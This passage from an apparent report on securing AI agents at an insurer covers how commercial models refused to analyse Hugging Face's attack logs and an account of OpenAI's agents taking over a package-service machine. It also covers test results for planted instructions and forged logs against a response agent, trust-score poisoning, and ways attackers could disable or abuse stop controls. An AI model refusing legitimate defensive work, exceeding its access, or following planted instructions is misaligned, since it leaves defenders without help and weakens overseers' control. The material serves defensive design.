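| Real threats handled correctly | 98% | 96% | 94% |
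| Wrong or destructive actions on harmless or low-risk events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive actions after planted instructions or forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock blocked 6% of the valid actions. It added 54 milliseconds to each decision, which is very little compared with the two to five seconds the model itself takes.

The zeros are encouraging, but the test was small. The 75 runs in the last row were repeats of only 15 incidents. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. The experiments used no real incidents, and they checked actions one at a time, so they did not test the rules about series of actions.

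When Addington switched off the check on the source of the evidence but left the other safeguards on, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded. This is hard to explain, because without any safeguards the agent had gone wrong in only 22% of runs with planted instructions or forged logs. The two tests may have counted success differently. The result still suggests that the source check provided most of the protection.

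That check uses a trust score between 0 and 1, which Agent-Lock updates after each incident:

new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved sound and 0 if it did not, and η sets how fast the score changes. With η at 0.1, two bad outcomes lower a score from 0.9 to 0.73. If the response agent needs a score of 0.8 to act, it can no longer use that source. Addington proves that these updates never permit a disruptive action against the most critical systems. But they could leave a real attack uncontained, because an attacker who fed misleading evidence to a good sensor could lower its score until Agent-Lock blocked justified stops.

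The list of systems also needs protection. Anyone who can edit it could mark a hijacked machine as critical, and Agent-Lock would then block any attempt to isolate that machine. In the published design, the software records the blocked action and returns an error to the response agent, but does not page anyone. The insurer should have it page someone, because there may be good reason to isolate even a login server once an attacker controls it.

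### When the disabled component was a defence

Suppose the claims agent compares each refund request with earlier claims and checks how recently the customer added the bank account. If staff take over with a shorter checklist, they may skip both checks. A fraudster who notices the outage, or causes it by triggering a shutdown, could then submit false claims prepared in advance.

Suppose there are 200 false refund claims for $400 each, 180 of them with newly added bank accounts. The agent's full checks would catch 90% of the false claims, and the shorter checklist would catch 60%. The insurer could also tell staff to hold every refund to a new bank account until the full checks are running again.

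| Who handles refunds | False claims paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent with full checks | 20 | $8,000 |
| Staff with the shorter checklist | 80 | $32,000 |
| Staff with the shorter checklist and a hold on new accounts | 26 | $10,400 |

In the last row, staff pay eight of the 20 false claims with older accounts, and 18 of the other 180 later get past the full checks.

The weaker checklist could add $24,000 to the $500 cost of blocking the agent's refunds. If a fraudster were always waiting to exploit it, the threshold for a refund block would rise from about 0.08% to 4.1% ($24,500 divided by $600,000). A single alert has only about a 1% chance of being true, so it would no longer justify a block. With the hold on new accounts, the threshold would be about 0.5%, so the insurer should still block refunds.

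The insurer won't know how often a fraudster is waiting, but on these figures, a refund block with the shorter checklist still saves money if one is waiting less than about 22% of the time. The hold is safer, although it delays refunds for honest customers who have just changed banks. In the longer term, the insurer should move the checks into the payment system, where they apply whether the agent or an employee requests the refund.

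A shutdown can also weaken the SOC. If the SOC sorted its alerts with the same rented model that the claims agent uses, taking that model offline would leave analysts with many unsorted alerts during an attack. The insurer's inventory should list which security tools depend on each model, so that staff can stop the claims agent without stopping those tools.

### Why Hugging Face analysed the attack with its own copy of a model

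In July 2026, commercial AI models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, so the company lost access to an AI tool even though it had not shut anything down. Its responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through, and their requests contained real attack commands and malicious code.

The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Analysis agents running on it reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days, but does not describe a measured comparison. Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

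Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. The advice applies to any team that relies on an outside supplier's model, because the supplier's safeguards may react to the evidence the team needs to analyse. The team's own containment can also cut off its access to the model. If the insurer blocks all outbound traffic to stop a data theft, its analysts can't reach a model on someone else's servers.

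A local model needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, which may be too expensive for a small insurer. It could instead arrange access for security work with two suppliers and keep enough analysts who can read logs without AI. Whichever model the team uses, attack logs may contain text written to mislead it. The model should therefore not be able to stop systems or delete files, and an analyst should check its main findings against the original records.

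### Guarding the stop control without slowing it

The first safeguard is to keep the stop control's credentials away from the agents and from everyday accounts. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that NVIDIA's security testers repeatedly found missing access controls and unencrypted passwords or keys when testing AI agents. After Triton, CISA (2022) urged energy companies to separate office networks from industrial control systems and to require more than a password at login. The insurer could likewise put the stop console on its own network and require a physical security key. These steps add only seconds to a stop if staff keep the key within reach.

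The heartbeat service needs the same protection, because an attacker who controlled it could withhold permission from every agent, or keep renewing permission for an agent that staff wanted to stop.

A control on the same machine as the agent is weak if the agent can take over that machine, as OpenAI's agents did with a machine running the package service. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, a product for this problem. It runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. The processor sits on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry can cut off an agent even if the server's own software is no longer trustworthy (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry also looks for signs of tampering in the memory where the agent runs.

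NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but its announcement includes no test results. NVIDIA presents Sentry as a reference design for other companies to build on. The announcement's availability notice lists OpenShell, the companion software that confines agents, but not Sentry. An insurer that runs its agent on rented servers would need a provider that offers the hardware.

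Separate hardware also does little against a thief who logs in as the administrator and rewrites the rules. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that customers have to write those rules themselves, and that the platform does not prevent a model from deceiving people or making mistakes. If the insurer's rules allow refunds of up to $500, a hijacked agent could still issue them.

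A second, independent control can help, but the insurer has to decide whether one control can stop the agent alone. VentureBeat describes a combination in which CrowdStrike's software checks agents inside OpenShell while Cisco's checks them at the edge of the network. If either control can stop the agent, an attacker must defeat both to prevent a stop but only has to trigger one to cause an outage. Requiring both for a stop makes an outage harder to cause but a stop easier to prevent. Either control should be able to stop the claims agent, since refunds can wait.

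The same conflict arises when a stop needs approval from two people. Suppose ten employees can each order a stop of every AI agent in the company, and each employee's account has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one account is stolen that year is about 18%, and the chance that at least two are stolen is about 1.6%. Two-person approval therefore makes misuse about 11 times less likely. It would help much less if one attack on the login system exposed all ten accounts.

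Suppose two of these employees are on call at night, and each has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes. If either can order the stop alone, there is a 99% chance that someone can act in time. If both must approve, the chance falls to 81%, and an attacker could lower it further by locking one of them out. Adding a third person and requiring approval from any two of the three would raise it to about 97%.

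Addington includes approval by several people among Agent-Lock's rules but does not measure the delay it adds. The insurer can avoid most of that delay by requiring a second person only for broad stops. One analyst should still be able to hold refunds or stop the claims agent. The order that most needs a second approval is cutting off the rented model for every department, which the authority table lets the incident commander do without anyone else's approval. The console should also count narrow stops, because someone who has stolen one account could otherwise disable the agents one by one. For instance, after one person has stopped three agents in an hour, the next stop could require a colleague's approval.

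Changes to the stop control itself, such as muting a trigger, adding an administrator or editing the list of critical systems, are rarely urgent, so they can always require two people. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends digitally signed security policies, which would let the gateway reject rules that nobody had approved. An attacker trying to prevent a stop would then have to get past two people on an ordinary working day, but an analyst working alone at night could still stop the claims agent.

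Staff also need a way to stop agents when the console is down or an attacker controls it. They could disconnect the agent's machine, or phone the bank and ask it to suspend payments. The instructions should be on paper, with the phone numbers and a sealed emergency password, because staff can't read them on a computer that keeps restarting. The password could be stolen, so the insurer should store it in a safe, record each use and replace it afterwards.

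A drill can test these arrangements by taking away tools staff expect to have. The insurer could declare the console unusable and time how long staff take to stop a test agent without it. It could then send 100 simulated refund requests through the manual process, ten of them false, and count how many false ones staff approve. Analysts could also give an old attack log to their backup model and see whether it refuses to analyze it. If staff approve four of the ten false requests, the insurer should tighten the checklist before it relies on a refund block.
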